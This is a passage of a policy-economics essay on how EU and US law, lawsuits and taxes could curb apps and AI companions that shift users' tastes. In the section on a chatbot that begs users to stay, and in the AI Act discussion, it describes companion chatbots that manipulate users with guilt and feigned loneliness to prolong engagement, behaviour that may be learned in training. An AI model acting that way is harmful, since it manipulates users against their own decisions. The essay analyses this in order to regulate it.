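European law focuses on a person's decision and mostly doesn't require proof that it injured her. Under the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive of 2005, a practice is unfair if it falls short of the care people can expect from an honest trader and is likely to materially distort the average consumer's economic behaviour. Distorting it means appreciably impairing her ability to make an informed decision, so that she makes one she wouldn't otherwise have made. The directive also bans aggressive practices, such as harassment and undue influence, and its annex lists practices that are always unfair.

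Suppose a customer decides to cancel a €10 streaming subscription, but the service wears her down with pop-ups until she keeps it, and she then gets €12 of enjoyment from it. Under the American test she has gained €2, so an injury would be hard to show. The pop-ups may still be unfair under the directive, because they changed a decision she had already made. A regulator applying the directive doesn't have to put a price on the harm or subtract any benefits, which avoids most of the measurement problems that a tax would face.

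The directive covers "transactional decisions", which the European Commission has for some years interpreted to include a decision to keep using a service. A feed that keeps someone scrolling can therefore break the law even if it doesn't sell them anything.

The directive only partly fits a change in tastes. The app's user wouldn't be spending her Fridays with a chatbot if the company hadn't influenced her, so she has made a decision that she wouldn't otherwise have made. But she knows what the app is, what it costs and what she is giving up, and she prefers it, so it is hard to argue that she can no longer make an informed decision. A regulator would do better to ask whether the chatbot pressured her on the evenings when her tastes were changing.

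Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, which has applied to most platforms since 2024, is a more direct ban. It forbids online platforms to design their interfaces in a way that deceives or manipulates users, or otherwise impairs their ability to make free and informed decisions. However, the ban excludes the many practices that the 2005 directive or EU data protection law already covers. It also applies only to platforms, meaning services that spread users' content to the public, so it probably doesn't cover a private conversation with a chatbot.

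Other parts of the same law have more force against feeds. In February 2026, the Commission preliminarily found that a short-video platform's addictive design broke the Digital Services Act, according to the Chinese newspaper report *欧盟围堵算法成瘾* (张, 2026). The Commission objected to infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and highly personalised recommendations.

The EU's AI Act is the only one of these laws written with AI systems in mind. Since February 2025, Article 5(1)(a) has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques, if four things are true:

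- the aim or the effect is to materially distort someone's behaviour
- the system does this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision
- the person makes a decision that they wouldn't otherwise have made
- this causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm to that person or to someone else

The fine for breaking the ban can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A system only needs to have the effect of distorting people's behaviour, so a company can't defend itself by saying it didn't intend to. The Commission's guidelines suggest that the ban can also cover a system that picked up manipulative techniques during training. That matters for chatbots and recommenders, which could learn to shift users' tastes without anyone designing them to.

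The AI Act also counts harm to "someone else", so it covers the friends whom the American test seems to leave out. Significant harm is a high threshold, though. The law's introductory recitals mention harm to physical or psychological health or to financial interests, including harm that builds up over time. A six-point rise in people's wish for AI companionship, such as Kirk and colleagues found, would be unlikely to qualify, but the harm to a user who had stopped seeing other people might.

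### The Digital Fairness Act

The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), proposed on 11 November, would lower this threshold. It would repeal the 2005 directive and replace 27 sets of national rules with a single regulation that applies directly. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, have not yet taken positions on the proposal, and the rules would apply only 12 months after the final version came into force.

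The Commission's reasons for the proposal include harm to people's mental and physical wellbeing as well as to their economic interests. *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, by Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), notes that this proposal and one for children, the KIDS Act, are the first EU legislative texts to use the term "addictive design" in their binding provisions.

Article 10, the general rule on interfaces, would forbid traders to design or run an interface in a way "likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or to otherwise materially distort their economic behaviour (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). The wording comes from the Digital Services Act, but the new rule would apply to every business with an online interface, including those that run companion apps. Unlike the AI Act's ban, it has no threshold of harm.

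An annex would then list ten practices that are unfair in all circumstances. They include:

- false claims that a product is nearly sold out
- extras that the seller has ticked in advance
- fake notifications
- repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision
- deliberately complicated ways of refusing

The Commission could add to the list without a new law. This should make it harder for companies to replace a forbidden feature with a similar one. In *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this power but think it should also cover the directive's older list, since companies invent unfair practices offline too.

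Article 17, on addictive features, is the part of the draft that matters most for changes in taste. It covers features that a company designed to encourage compulsive or excessive use, or could reasonably have foreseen would encourage it. Examples are autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling, rewards for using an app many days in a row, and notifications unrelated to the user's own activity. According to 张, the draft also covers AI systems that simulate a personal relationship to keep people interacting. Companies could keep all of these features for adults but would have to let people turn them off.

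An off switch for autoplay is a commitment device, a tool people use to restrict their own later choices. The time limits in the 2020 social media experiment worked similarly and reduced use, but changes to them took effect only the next day. An off switch will help less if a user can turn autoplay back on as soon as she misses it.

The switch helps people who want to use a product less than they do. Someone who has come to prefer a chatbot to her friends doesn't want to make it colder, so she won't use the switch. It could still protect her if the company offered it when she first opened the app, before her tastes had changed.

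Other provisions mostly protect people's money. Games would have to show what items cost in real currency, companies couldn't sell random prizes known as loot boxes to minors, and a free trial couldn't turn into a paid subscription unless the customer actively accepted. The proposal also has rules on AI agents that do things like shop on people's behalf. Such an agent can influence how its user spends money without changing her tastes, for example by booking a hotel that pays the agent's maker a commission. Sibony and colleagues leave open whether the proposal protects people well enough from AI agents.

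For large cross-border breaches, the Commission could impose fines of up to 6% of a company's worldwide turnover. In cross-border cases that national authorities handle, the maximum fine would have to be at least 4% of turnover in the countries concerned. A company with €10 billion in worldwide turnover could face a fine of €600 million, but a manipulative design that added 2% of turnover to its annual profits would bring in that much in three years. The fine deters such a design only if regulators act quickly, or if companies also fear other consequences, such as private lawsuits and orders to change the product.

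### What is in the €13.7 billion?

The Commission's impact assessment estimates that the proposed measures would prevent €13.7 billion of harm to consumers a year, including the value of lost time. 张 reports from the same assessment that the measures would prevent €88.4 billion in financial losses between 2025 and 2035, and that compliance would cost businesses €678 million a year. The estimated yearly benefit is therefore about 20 times the yearly cost.

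Spread evenly over the period, the financial losses come to between €8 billion and €9 billion a year. If the figures are comparable, lost time makes up the remaining €5 billion or so, or around €12 per person in the EU. That is consistent with the American estimate of $20.3 billion a year from overuse of social media, or about $80 per user, because the law would prevent only some of the overuse.

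The €13.7 billion total counts only money and time, so, like the social media estimate, it leaves out most of the harm a change in tastes might cause. The figure is a reason to pass the law, but it is not evidence for or against harm from changed tastes.

### Too weak for some, too vague for others

Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, a policy adviser at the campaign group European Digital Rights, welcomes the list of banned practices but thinks the proposal leaves too much work to users. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) reports in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered a stricter rule requiring companies to turn off attention-maximising features by default for everyone, but rejected it partly because it would disrupt business models and consumers' experience. Yet among respondents to the Commission's consultation who supported EU action on addictive design, 58% wanted such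 features to be off until a user turned them on.

The default setting could matter more than anything else in Article 17. If only one user in ten ever changes a setting, a feature will run for 90% of users if it is on by default and 10% if it is off by default. The people who responded to the consultation and favoured action were not a random sample, so the 58% doesn't show what Europeans in general want. But the Commission's reason for rejecting the stricter rule is weak, because a business model that depends on people not finding a switch is close to what the law is meant to stop.

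Domínguez de Olazábal also expects a repeat of cookie banners, where companies made refusing so tedious that people blamed the law. Article 29 of the proposal would partly address this by forbidding any conduct, including interface design, that undermines the new rules. A company that buried the off switch under six menus would violate the article. Another criticism, which is harder to answer, is that a company might argue its chatbot can't be manipulative because users can turn the feature off. The proposal doesn't make clear whether that defence would work.

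Critics also disagree about who counts as vulnerable. When a company targets vulnerable consumers, regulators can judge the practice by its effect on them. The 2005 directive defined these consumers by infirmity, age or credulity. The proposal adds any circumstance "of such gravity as to impair the consumer's judgment". Sibony and colleagues welcome this because it recognises that vulnerability can come from a person's situation. Domínguez de Olazábal thinks the gravity requirement is too strict because exhaustion or loneliness can change how anyone responds to pressure. The dispute is important for companion apps because many of their users are lonely, and ordinary loneliness may not be grave enough to qualify.

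Before the proposal came out, the DSA Observatory's *Policy Brief DFA* (2026) called for a broader law that would cover all online influences on people and treat the exploitation of digital vulnerability as a failure of professional care. That approach would have suited changes in taste better than a list of features does. The Commission kept the narrower idea of a commercial practice and dropped a general ban on personalised advertising that exploits people's vulnerabilities, although its own impact assessment had favoured the ban.

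The opposite complaint is that nobody can tell what the law forbids. The American think tank ITIF (2026), in a statement by Patrick Grady, calls addictive design a "made-up category". It points out that social media addiction isn't a recognised disorder, and argues that if "excessive" use makes a feature addictive, gripping books and television might be addictive too. The criticism of the word is right, since hardly any of the evidence on these features concerns clinical addiction, but it is less convincing as an objection to the rule. Allcott and colleagues measured overuse against people's own plans, without diagnosing anyone. A law could define excessive use in the same way, and it would then apply to a book only if readers generally wished they had read less of it.

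"Manipulate" is harder to define. The law firm Goodwin complains in *Background* (2025) that EU laws already describe dark patterns with several verbs, such as "coerce", "deceive", "subvert" and "materially distort". Companies can't be sure which law applies, and two regulators may pursue them for the same design. Other opponents conclude that a new law is unnecessary. Goutbeek reports in *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth* (2025) that Apple, Google and TikTok told the Commission that existing law already deals with these harms. Peters makes a similar complaint for a technology industry association in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules* (2026).

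These objections are hard to reconcile, because if existing law already forbids the same conduct, companies have had years to work out what it means. Domínguez de Olazábal accepts that existing law often covers deceptive design, but replies that companies kept using such designs because regulators had to prove unfairness case by case. The list of ten practices is the best answer to both sides, since it is clear to companies and quick for regulators to apply. Whether the law achieves much will depend on how regulators apply it. In *Digitalregeln*, the German academics Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) think it could improve both consumer protection and legal certainty if regulators enforce it consistently.

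A vague law can also harm users. A company that can't tell which kinds of warmth count as manipulative may remove all of them. People who use its chatbot for comfort would then get a worse product, even though nobody had manipulated them.

### A chatbot that begs its users to stay

Suppose a user of a companion app types that she is going to bed. The chatbot replies that it will be lonely without her, asks whether it has upset her, and begs for five more minutes, and she stays for ten. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues found such replies in several popular apps. In their experiments, the replies made people engage up to 14 times as much after saying goodbye, mostly out of curiosity or anger rather than enjoyment.

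| Rule | What a regulator would have to show | Would the pleading break it? |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, unfairness | Substantial injury that users can't reasonably avoid and that benefits don't outweigh | Uncertain for adults, more likely for children |
| FTC, deception | A claim that would mislead reasonable users about something important | Possibly, if the chatbot claims to have feelings |
| Unfair Commercial Practices Directive | A distorted decision and a lack of professional care, or undue influence | Quite possibly |
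| Digital Services Act, Article 25 | A platform's interface that manipulates users | Probably not, because the conversation is private |
| AI Act, Article 5(1)(a) | Manipulation that is likely to cause significant harm | Only if some users are badly affected |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 10 (proposed) | An interface that is likely to manipulate consumers | Probably |
| Digital Fairness Act, Article 17 (proposed) | A feature that foreseeably encourages compulsive use | No, if users can switch it off |

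In the United States, the FTC would first have to find a substantial injury. A user who loses ten minutes three nights a week loses 26 hours a year. In the social media experiment, an hour of overuse cost people about 54 cents, so the yearly loss would be about $14. The FTC's 1980 statement allows a small harm to many people to count as substantial, so a total of $14 million across a million users might be enough. But the injury in the Epic and Amazon cases was unwanted charges, and a court might not accept lost time alone.

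Next, the company would say that she could simply have closed the app. The FTC's best reply is in the same 1980 statement, which treats an injury as unavoidable if a seller creates or takes advantage of an obstacle to people's free choice. Guilt is an obstacle of a sort, and a much bigger one for a lonely 13-year-old than for most adults. Comparing the injury with the benefits would be the easiest part for the FTC. It would be objecting only to the chatbot's pleading, so the company couldn't count the other features users like as benefits, and a chatbot that says "good night" instead is just as useful.

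A deception claim would not require proof of injury. The chatbot said that it would be lonely, and the company presumably can't show that this is true. The company would argue that reasonable adults know they are talking to software. That argument is weaker if the product makes people more inclined to believe that AI is conscious, as the relationship-seeking chatbots did in the trial by Kirk and colleagues.

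A European regulator could start from the fact that the user had decided to go to bed and the chatbot made her feel guilty enough to keep chatting. Continuing to use a service counts as a transactional decision, so the Unfair Commercial Practices Directive could already apply, either because the company fell short of professional care or because it used undue influence. The AI Act would be harder to use because it requires significant harm. Ten minutes of lost sleep doesn't meet that standard, although months of lost sleep might.

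Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act would make the case simpler, because a regulator would need to show only that the pleading was likely to manipulate people. If the chatbot pleaded several times, it might also fall under the ban on repeatedly trying to reverse a decision, though that rule seems to be written for pop-ups. The company could object that nobody designed the pleading and that it came out of training. That objection would probably fail if the company knew about the replies and left them in, because the article also covers how a company operates its interface.

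A ban on pleading would also be easy to enforce. An inspector could say goodbye to a chatbot a hundred times and read the replies, without running a trial or deciding which of the user's preferences count. The company could comply at almost no cost. For these reasons, pleading is a better target for a rule than most of the features lawmakers have tried to list.

A ban on manipulative design would protect a user's time more than her preferences. A chatbot needs to plead only with people who want to leave, and a user who has come to prefer it to her friends may keep talking until she falls asleep. Months of warm, attentive replies probably changed her preferences. No single reply would look manipulative to an inspector, and many users would be sorry to lose such replies.

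## Can liability make companies bear the cost?

Liability works like a tax that a company pays after the harm, and only if somebody sues and wins. In 2026 it cost Meta billions of dollars, and families and states have sued chatbot companies too. Nearly all of these suits concern mental illness, death, or false statements about a product's safety. A user who complained only that a product had changed her tastes would probably lose, and she might not want to sue.

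### What a company pays when few victims recover

Strict liability makes a company pay for the harm its product causes however careful it was, whereas negligence makes it pay only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in a 1947 case that a precaution is reasonable if it costs less than the harm it can be expected to prevent.

Suppose a chatbot does $1,000 of harm to each of a million users, or $1 billion in total. A modest redesign would cost the company $100 million and reduce the harm to $400 million. A drastic one would cost $400 million and reduce the harm to $250 million. The modest redesign is the reasonable one, because going further costs another $300 million and prevents only another $150 million of harm. The table is in millions of dollars, and the last three columns include the cost of the redesign.

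| Design | Remaining harm | Harm plus redesign | Company pays, strict liability | Company pays, negligence | Company pays, strict liability, 2% recover |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Modest redesign | 400 | 500 | 500 | 100 | 108 |
| Drastic redesign | 250 | 650 | 650 | 400 | 405 |

If every victim recovers in full, both rules lead the company to choose the modest redesign. Users bear the remaining $400 million under negligence, but under strict liability the company bears it and will try to include it in the price. Steven Shavell's *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980) shows that when customers don't foresee the harm, a price that includes it leads them to buy less of a product that stays dangerous even when its maker is careful. Strict liability is therefore closer to a Pigouvian tax than negligence is.

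If only 2% of victims recover damages, the company's bill for doing nothing falls to $20 million, and it leaves the chatbot as it is. A recovery rate that low is plausible for harm that builds up slowly and has several possible causes, since few people will hire a lawyer over $1,000. In this example, the company makes the modest redesign only if more than 10% of victims recover damages under negligence, or more than about 17% under strict liability. Negligence works slightly better because a company that takes reasonable care owes nothing under that rule.

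Courts could make up for victims who never collect damages by charging more to companies that lose. In *Punitive Damages* (1998), Mitchell Polinsky and Shavell argued that damages should equal the harm divided by the chance that the company has to pay. If that chance is 2%, each successful plaintiff would get $50,000 for $1,000 of harm. But the Supreme Court said in 2003 that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be constitutional. If punitive damages were nine times the compensation, the company would pay $10,000 to each of 20,000 successful plaintiffs, or $200 million in all. That would be enough to bring about the modest redesign, but juries can award punitive damages only for especially bad conduct.

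### K.G.M. v. Meta

The first social media addiction case to reach a jury was a negligence case. The plaintiff, known in court as K.G.M. or Kaley, sued in Los Angeles in July 2023, according to Crowell's *Landmark Verdicts Against Meta and YouTube Signal New Era* (2026). She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at nine. Her lawyers argued that endless feeds, autoplay and notifications had hooked her, and that her compulsive use had worsened her mental health. TikTok and Snap settled before the trial, which left Meta and Google's YouTube as defendants.

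On 25 March 2026, after more than 40 hours of deliberation, the jury found both companies liable. *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable* (Huamani and Ortutay, 2026) reports that 10 of the 12 jurors agreed, one more than the law required. In answering the questions about Meta on the Los Angeles Superior Court's *Verdict Form* (2026), the jury found that the company was negligent in designing or operating Instagram, that this negligence was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M., and that Meta knew or should have known of the danger to minors. The jury also found that both companies had failed to give adequate warnings.

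Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) calls the verdict the first in which a jury has treated social media apps as defective products. But the questions on the verdict form were about negligence, so the verdict doesn't make companies pay for harm that reasonable care would not have prevented.

The jury awarded $3 million in compensation and $3 million in punitive damages, and assigned 70% of the responsibility to Meta and 30% to YouTube. Meta therefore owes $4.2 million and Google, which owns YouTube, owes $1.8 million. Punitive damages equal to the compensation would be the right amount to account for uncompensated victims if half of all victims won compensation.

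Causation was the weakest part of K.G.M.'s case. Meta blamed her turbulent home life and noted that none of her therapists had identified social media as the cause of her problems. YouTube said she had watched its endless feed of short videos for only about a minute a day on average. But she had to show only that each company's negligence was a substantial factor in causing her harm, and a jury can find that even when there were other causes.

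Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused on 9 June to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, and upheld the punitive damages, according to MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026). Meta filed its notice of appeal on 7 July, as ABC News' *Meta appeals landmark jury verdict that found it to blame* (2026) reports, and YouTube filed its own on 13 July. The companies are likely to challenge the evidence on causation and the judge's view of their legal immunity, according to The Race to the Bottom's *K.G.M. v. Meta Platforms, Inc*.

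### Was it the design or the posts?

That immunity comes from Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which generally protects online companies from liability for what their users post. K.G.M. avoided it by suing over how the apps deliver posts, and the court told jurors to ignore what the posts contained. Before the trial, the companies asked Kuhl to end the case. According to Pearl Cohen's *California State Court Jury Find Meta and Google Liable for Teen Addiction*, she rejected a "but-for" test, under which a company would be immune whenever the harm couldn't have happened without users' content. In June she found substantial evidence that Instagram's design had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform" (Insurance Journal, 2026).

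Meta argues that the addiction came from messages, likes and photos, which other people supplied. Techdirt's *The Social Media Addiction Verdicts Are Built On A Scientific Premise* (2026) objects more broadly that plaintiffs' lawyers have made Section 230 meaningless by relabelling editorial decisions as design defects. A court can still examine whether a feed's design is defective, even though the feed would addict nobody without content.

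The objection is more convincing for changes in taste. A feed that turns a reader of novels into a fan of sports cars does it mostly by choosing which videos to show, much as an editor chooses what to publish. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated some decisions about what appears in a feed as protected speech, but left open whether feeds that respond only to users' behaviour are protected. The design features that are easiest to sue over, such as autoplay, may therefore do less to change what people want than the choice of videos does.

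Higher courts have yet to settle the Section 230 question. More than 3,000 similar lawsuits are in federal court, according to Insurance Journal's *Appeals Court* (2026). On 10 August a federal appeals court ruled that the companies had appealed too early in their attempt to have the claims thrown out. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can’t Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) explains that the judges did not rule on the merits, and that the companies must wait until the cases end to appeal. Even a company that would eventually win must first pay for a long lawsuit, which small companies can afford less easily than Meta.

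### Small cheques to users, large ones to states

Since K.G.M.'s verdict, individual plaintiffs in the Los Angeles test cases have settled or withdrawn, and the large sums have gone to states.

| Case | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A 15-year-old from Florida against four companies | YouTube, TikTok and Snap settled; he dropped his claim against Meta in July 2026 without payment |
| Two plaintiffs against Meta and Snap | Meta and Snap settled during jury selection, in October and November 2026 |
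| New Mexico against Meta, over child safety | $375 million from a jury in March 2026; $567 million more and an order to change its apps from a judge in August |
| 47 states and the District of Columbia against Meta | Settlement in August 2026 for up to $17.1 billion and changes to Facebook and Instagram |
| New Mexico against Meta, over privacy and other statements | $25 billion, ordered by a judge in October 2026 |

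Constantin (2026), in *Meta avoids second social media addiction trial as teenage plaintiff drops case*, reports that the Florida teenager wanted to avoid a gruelling trial. The next trial never began because Snap reached agreements with both plaintiffs, according to Law360's *Snap Inks 11th Hour Deals Ending Social Media Harm Trial*. Settlements spare plaintiffs a trial, but they also leave other companies unsure which features a jury would condemn.

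The sums paid to states are large because the law sets penalties per violation, regardless of the harm each one causes. In the first New Mexico case, the jury imposed the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation, so $375 million corresponds to 75,000 violations. *No corporation is too powerful* (Hendricks, 2026) reports that the jury in the second case counted 43,899,720 violations. At $5,000 each, that came to about $219 billion, which the judge cut to $25 billion, or about $570 per violation. Ars Technica's *Meta can't stop states' $1.4 trillion lawsuit from going to trial* (2026) reports that Meta had calculated that the other states' demands would exceed $1.4 trillion. Meta settled for about 1% of that. A corrective price would have to be based on how an extra hour of Instagram affects a teenager, which none of these figures measures.

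Liability payments may still be large enough to change companies' behaviour. Investors seemed unconcerned by the $942 million from the first New Mexico case, according to the Associated Press' *New Mexico attorney general hopes Meta ruling leads to Big Tech review* (2026). Meta's profit in 2025 was about $60 billion, so it earns that much in about six days, but the $17.1 billion settlement would take about three and a half months.

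Much of this money is a penalty for what Meta said about its products. The first New Mexico jury found that it had misled consumers about safety, and the trial that ended in the multistate settlement was over whether it had hidden or played down harm to minors, according to Law360's *Meta Makes $17B Deal With States Over Child Harms*. The states also complained about the products' design. But a company could avoid part of this liability by being more candid, without changing what its product does to people.

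Court orders and settlements can change the product directly. Calvert (2026) argues in *Lessons from New Mexico* that judges shouldn't use public nuisance law, which deals with harm to the community at large, to force design changes on services that carry speech. This objection is serious for an order about which posts to recommend, but weaker for one about sending notifications at night.

School districts have also brought public nuisance claims against social media companies, seeking money to cover the costs that pupils' use of the apps creates for schools. Schools play no part in a pupil's decision to open Instagram, so their claims come closest of all these suits to the textbook externality.

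### Chatbots that write their own content

Section 230 is a weaker shield for a chatbot company, because its own model writes the replies. Free speech is the more important defence.

In October 2024, Megan Garcia sued the maker of Character.AI, its founders and Google after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, died by suicide. He had spent months talking to the app's chatbots. Her claims in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* included strict product liability, negligence, wrongful death and unfair trade practices. She alleged that he had withdrawn from his family and quit his school basketball team. Those look like changes in what he wanted to do, but Garcia presented them as evidence that his mental health had declined, and treated his death as the injury.

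In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway allowed most of the claims to proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about ideas the chatbots expressed. She also declined, at that early stage, to treat the chatbots' output as protected speech. Character Technologies and Google agreed in January 2026 to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no appeals court reviewed the ruling.

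Conway's line between design and ideas is hard to draw for a chatbot that wins people over by talking to them. A missing age check is plainly a design choice. A chatbot's warmth is also designed, through training, but it reaches the user only as words. A company sued over months of affectionate replies would say it was being sued over what the chatbot said.

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI in August 2025 after their 16-year-old son, Adam, who had first used ChatGPT for schoolwork, died by suicide. In *Raine v. OpenAI*, they allege that the company designed GPT-4o to make users psychologically dependent and released it without adequate safety testing. They bring claims for product liability, negligence and wrongful death, and seek damages and safeguards such as age checks. OpenAI denied responsibility in its answer that November. It said that Adam had been at risk before he used ChatGPT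 and had broken its terms of use, and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times.

Seven more suits against OpenAI followed that month. Four were about deaths, and in the other three the plaintiffs said ChatGPT had contributed to mental breakdowns. Those three come somewhat closer to a claim about changed minds, though each still rests on an illness.

States have also started to sue. Kentucky sued Character Technologies in January 2026, and Florida has sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, over chatbot safety, according to a headline in Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026). A state can sue without waiting for each victim to hire a lawyer, so its suits can partly make up for the 98% of victims in the example who never recover damages.

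Lawsuits can lead companies to change their products before a court orders them to. Character.AI stopped allowing under-18s to have open-ended conversations with its chatbots in November 2025, while Garcia's case was pending. OpenAI added parental controls to ChatGPT a month after the Raines sued. Both companies were also under pressure from regulators and the press, so the changes can't be attributed to the lawsuits alone. Character.AI's ban was also a broad precaution that cut off teenagers who were using the chatbots harmlessly.

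### Europe's new Product Liability Directive

The EU's Product Liability Directive of 2024 (Directive 2024/2853) explicitly covers software, including AI systems. It applies, through each member state's national laws, to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. Older products stay under the previous rules, but a substantial modification can make a product count as new, which could matter a lot for chatbots because companies update them often.

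Liability is strict in the sense that a claimant doesn't have to show carelessness. She has to prove three things:

- the product was defective, meaning that it lacked the safety people are entitled to expect or that the law requires
- she suffered a kind of damage that the directive covers
- the defect caused the damage

A court deciding whether a product was defective considers its foreseeable uses, the needs of the people it is meant for, and the effect of any ability to keep learning after release. A companion app for lonely people might therefore have to be safer for lonely people than a general assistant.

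The directive also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order the company to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the company refuses. If technical complexity makes a defect or its effects excessively difficult to prove, the claimant may need to show only that they are likely. The court then presumes them unless the company proves otherwise. These rules should help people who sue over chatbots, because companies hold most of the evidence about how a model behaves and what it does to users.

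The kinds of damage covered are narrower, limited to death, personal injury, damage to property, and the loss of data not used professionally. Personal injury includes "medically recognised damage to psychological health", so a user with depression may have a claim, but one who has come to prefer a chatbot to her friends doesn't, because that isn't an illness. Dependence on AI may not qualify either. Claims Journal's commentary argues that generative AI has addictive properties, but accepts that medicine doesn't yet formally recognise it as addictive.

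A company may also point to the directive's recitals, under which information, such as the content of e-books and media files, isn't a product. A chatbot's replies are information in one sense, but they are also how the software performs its function, and courts will have to decide which matters more.

### Suing over a changed taste

If the user who gave up Fridays with her friends for a companion app sued its maker, most American courts would probably dismiss her claim for lack of a recognized injury. She isn't ill, and she has lost no money beyond the app's fee. Courts do award damages for lost enjoyment of life, but usually only after some other injury, such as a broken back. They are wary of claims for purely emotional harm, and hers would be even harder to win because she isn't distressed.

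If a court let her case continue, she would have to show what her tastes were before she used the app. The app's logs begin on the day she first opened it, so they contain no baseline. Old messages and her friends' testimony could show that she used to go out every Friday, but not whether she valued those evenings at $20 or went because she had nothing better to do.

Causation would be harder to prove, even with evidence from a good experiment. If the groups in the four-week British trial by Kirk and colleagues were equal in size, about 25% of people with a relationship-seeking chatbot came to want it more while liking it less, compared with 21% of those with an aloof one. The chance that the chatbot's manner caused any particular case is then about one in six. Civil courts generally require a cause to be more likely than not, so all of these users could lose, although the design affected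 about four people in 100. Giving each user a sixth of her damages would charge the company the right amount. Some American courts do something similar for patients who lose a chance of recovery through a doctor's mistake, but it is unusual elsewhere.

The company would also say that she consented, because she chose an app advertised as a companion and got what was advertised. She could reply that she didn't foresee the change, but that would be less convincing if the company had warned her. A duty to disclose could therefore reduce a company's liability, even if hardly anyone acts on the warning. The consent defence is weaker when the user is a child, which may help explain why so many of these suits are about children.

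Her damages would depend on which tastes the court used. She loses $884 a year ($17 an evening) by her old tastes and gains $52 by her new ones. Courts normally try to put a victim back where she would have been without the wrong, which favours using the old tastes. They also compensate people who lose a leg, even those who later say they are as happy as before. But $884 wouldn't pay for a lawyer. A class action would spread the cost over many users, but judges may refuse to allow one when baseline and causation must be proved separately for each member.

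Users who like an app and are happy with their new tastes will never sue, so the company's liability for changing those tastes is close to zero, however large the change. Most claims will come from people who now regret using the app, or from parents who object to what it did to their children.

Her friends have more reason to complain, and American law once had a similar claim. Under a tort called alienation of affections, a husband or wife could sue an outsider who had drawn the other's love away. Most states abolished it, partly because people used it for blackmail and partly because it treated a spouse's affection as property. In North Carolina, one of the few states that keep it, the plaintiff must prove that the couple had genuine love, that it was destroyed, and that the defendant's wrongful acts caused this. That comes close to proving a baseline, a change and a cause. But the tort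 protects only marriages, so it wouldn't help friends, and a spouse who sued a chatbot company would be stretching a law that judges already distrust.

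## When does a price work better than a rule or a user's right?

A tax suits harm that rises evenly as a company adds more of a feature, because the company can then work out how much of the feature is worth keeping. A cap is safer if the harm rises steeply past some point. A right to refuse works well only if users know what they would be giving up, and they often don't know this when a product changes their tastes.

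### A tax or a cap

A regulator who knew everything could get the same result from a tax or a cap. Weitzman's *Prices vs. Quantities* (1974) showed that the choice matters when the regulator is unsure how much profit a company would lose by complying. A tax fixes what each unit of a feature costs the company but leaves the number of units uncertain, and a cap does the reverse.

In the earlier model, each unit of taste-shifting features (m) earned the company 10, and m units cost m²/2 to build. Suppose instead that each unit earns either 8 or 12, with equal odds, and only the company knows which. The harm to users could follow one of two patterns:

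- even harm, where every unit costs users 4
- steep harm, where the first six units do no harm and each unit after that costs users 12

The table gives the best tax and the best cap for each pattern. Total welfare is the company's profit before tax minus the harm to users.

| Harm | Policy | m if a unit earns 8 | m if a unit earns 12 | Average total welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even | Tax of 4 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
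| Even | Cap of 6 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Steep | Tax of 6 | 2 | 6 | 34 |
| Steep | Cap of 6 | 6 | 6 | 42 |

When every unit does the same harm, the tax leads the company to keep exactly the units that are worth more than the harm they do. When harm rises steeply, the tax has to be high enough to stop the company at six units if the profit per unit is high. If the profit turns out to be low, the same tax leads the company to cut four harmless units.

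When the curves are smooth, the advantage of a tax over a cap is roughly

σ²(C − H) / 2C²

where σ² is the variance in the regulator's estimate of what one more unit earns the company, C is how quickly that profit falls as the company adds units, and H is how quickly the harm from one more unit rises. The tax wins if C is greater than H. With even harm, σ² is 4, C is 1 and H is 0, which gives the tax its advantage of 2.

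Uncertainty about the harm doesn't appear in the formula, because it makes a tax and a cap go wrong by the same amount on average, unless harm and profit rise together. Suppose each unit does users 2 of harm when it earns the company 8, and 6 when it earns 12. The average harm is still 4, but the cap now gives 18 and the tax only 16, because a taxed company keeps the most units when they do the most damage. Harm and profit seem likely to rise together for taste-shifting features, which earn money by making people want the product more, and this is a reason to lean towards caps.

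It is unclear whether the harm rises steeply. In Weitzman's example, harm rises steeply at the level of pollution that makes a river unfit for swimming. A user may have a similar threshold, since she can turn down several invitations before her friends stop asking. But users reach that point at different levels of a feature, so the total harm across millions of them probably rises more evenly than the harm to any one user. In British trials, Kirk and colleagues found that attachment was strongest at a moderately warm setting, which gives no sign of a sudden jump in the average.

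According to Weitzman, the case for a tax is also stronger when regulation covers many different companies, because those that can give up a feature cheaply will give up more of it. The case for a cap is stronger when an inspector can check whether a company complies but can't measure the amount. For instance, it is hard to measure how much pollution seeps out of an open-pit mine but easy to see whether the mine has installed the right equipment. A chatbot that begs users to stay is a similar case, and a ban on begging is a cap set at zero.

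### Who owns the right to shape a taste?

A legislature could also give users a right over how their preferences are formed. Calabresi and Melamed (1972) pointed out in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* that after deciding who holds a right, the state must still decide how to protect it.

| Protection | How a company could come to change a user's tastes | When it works best |
|---|---|---|
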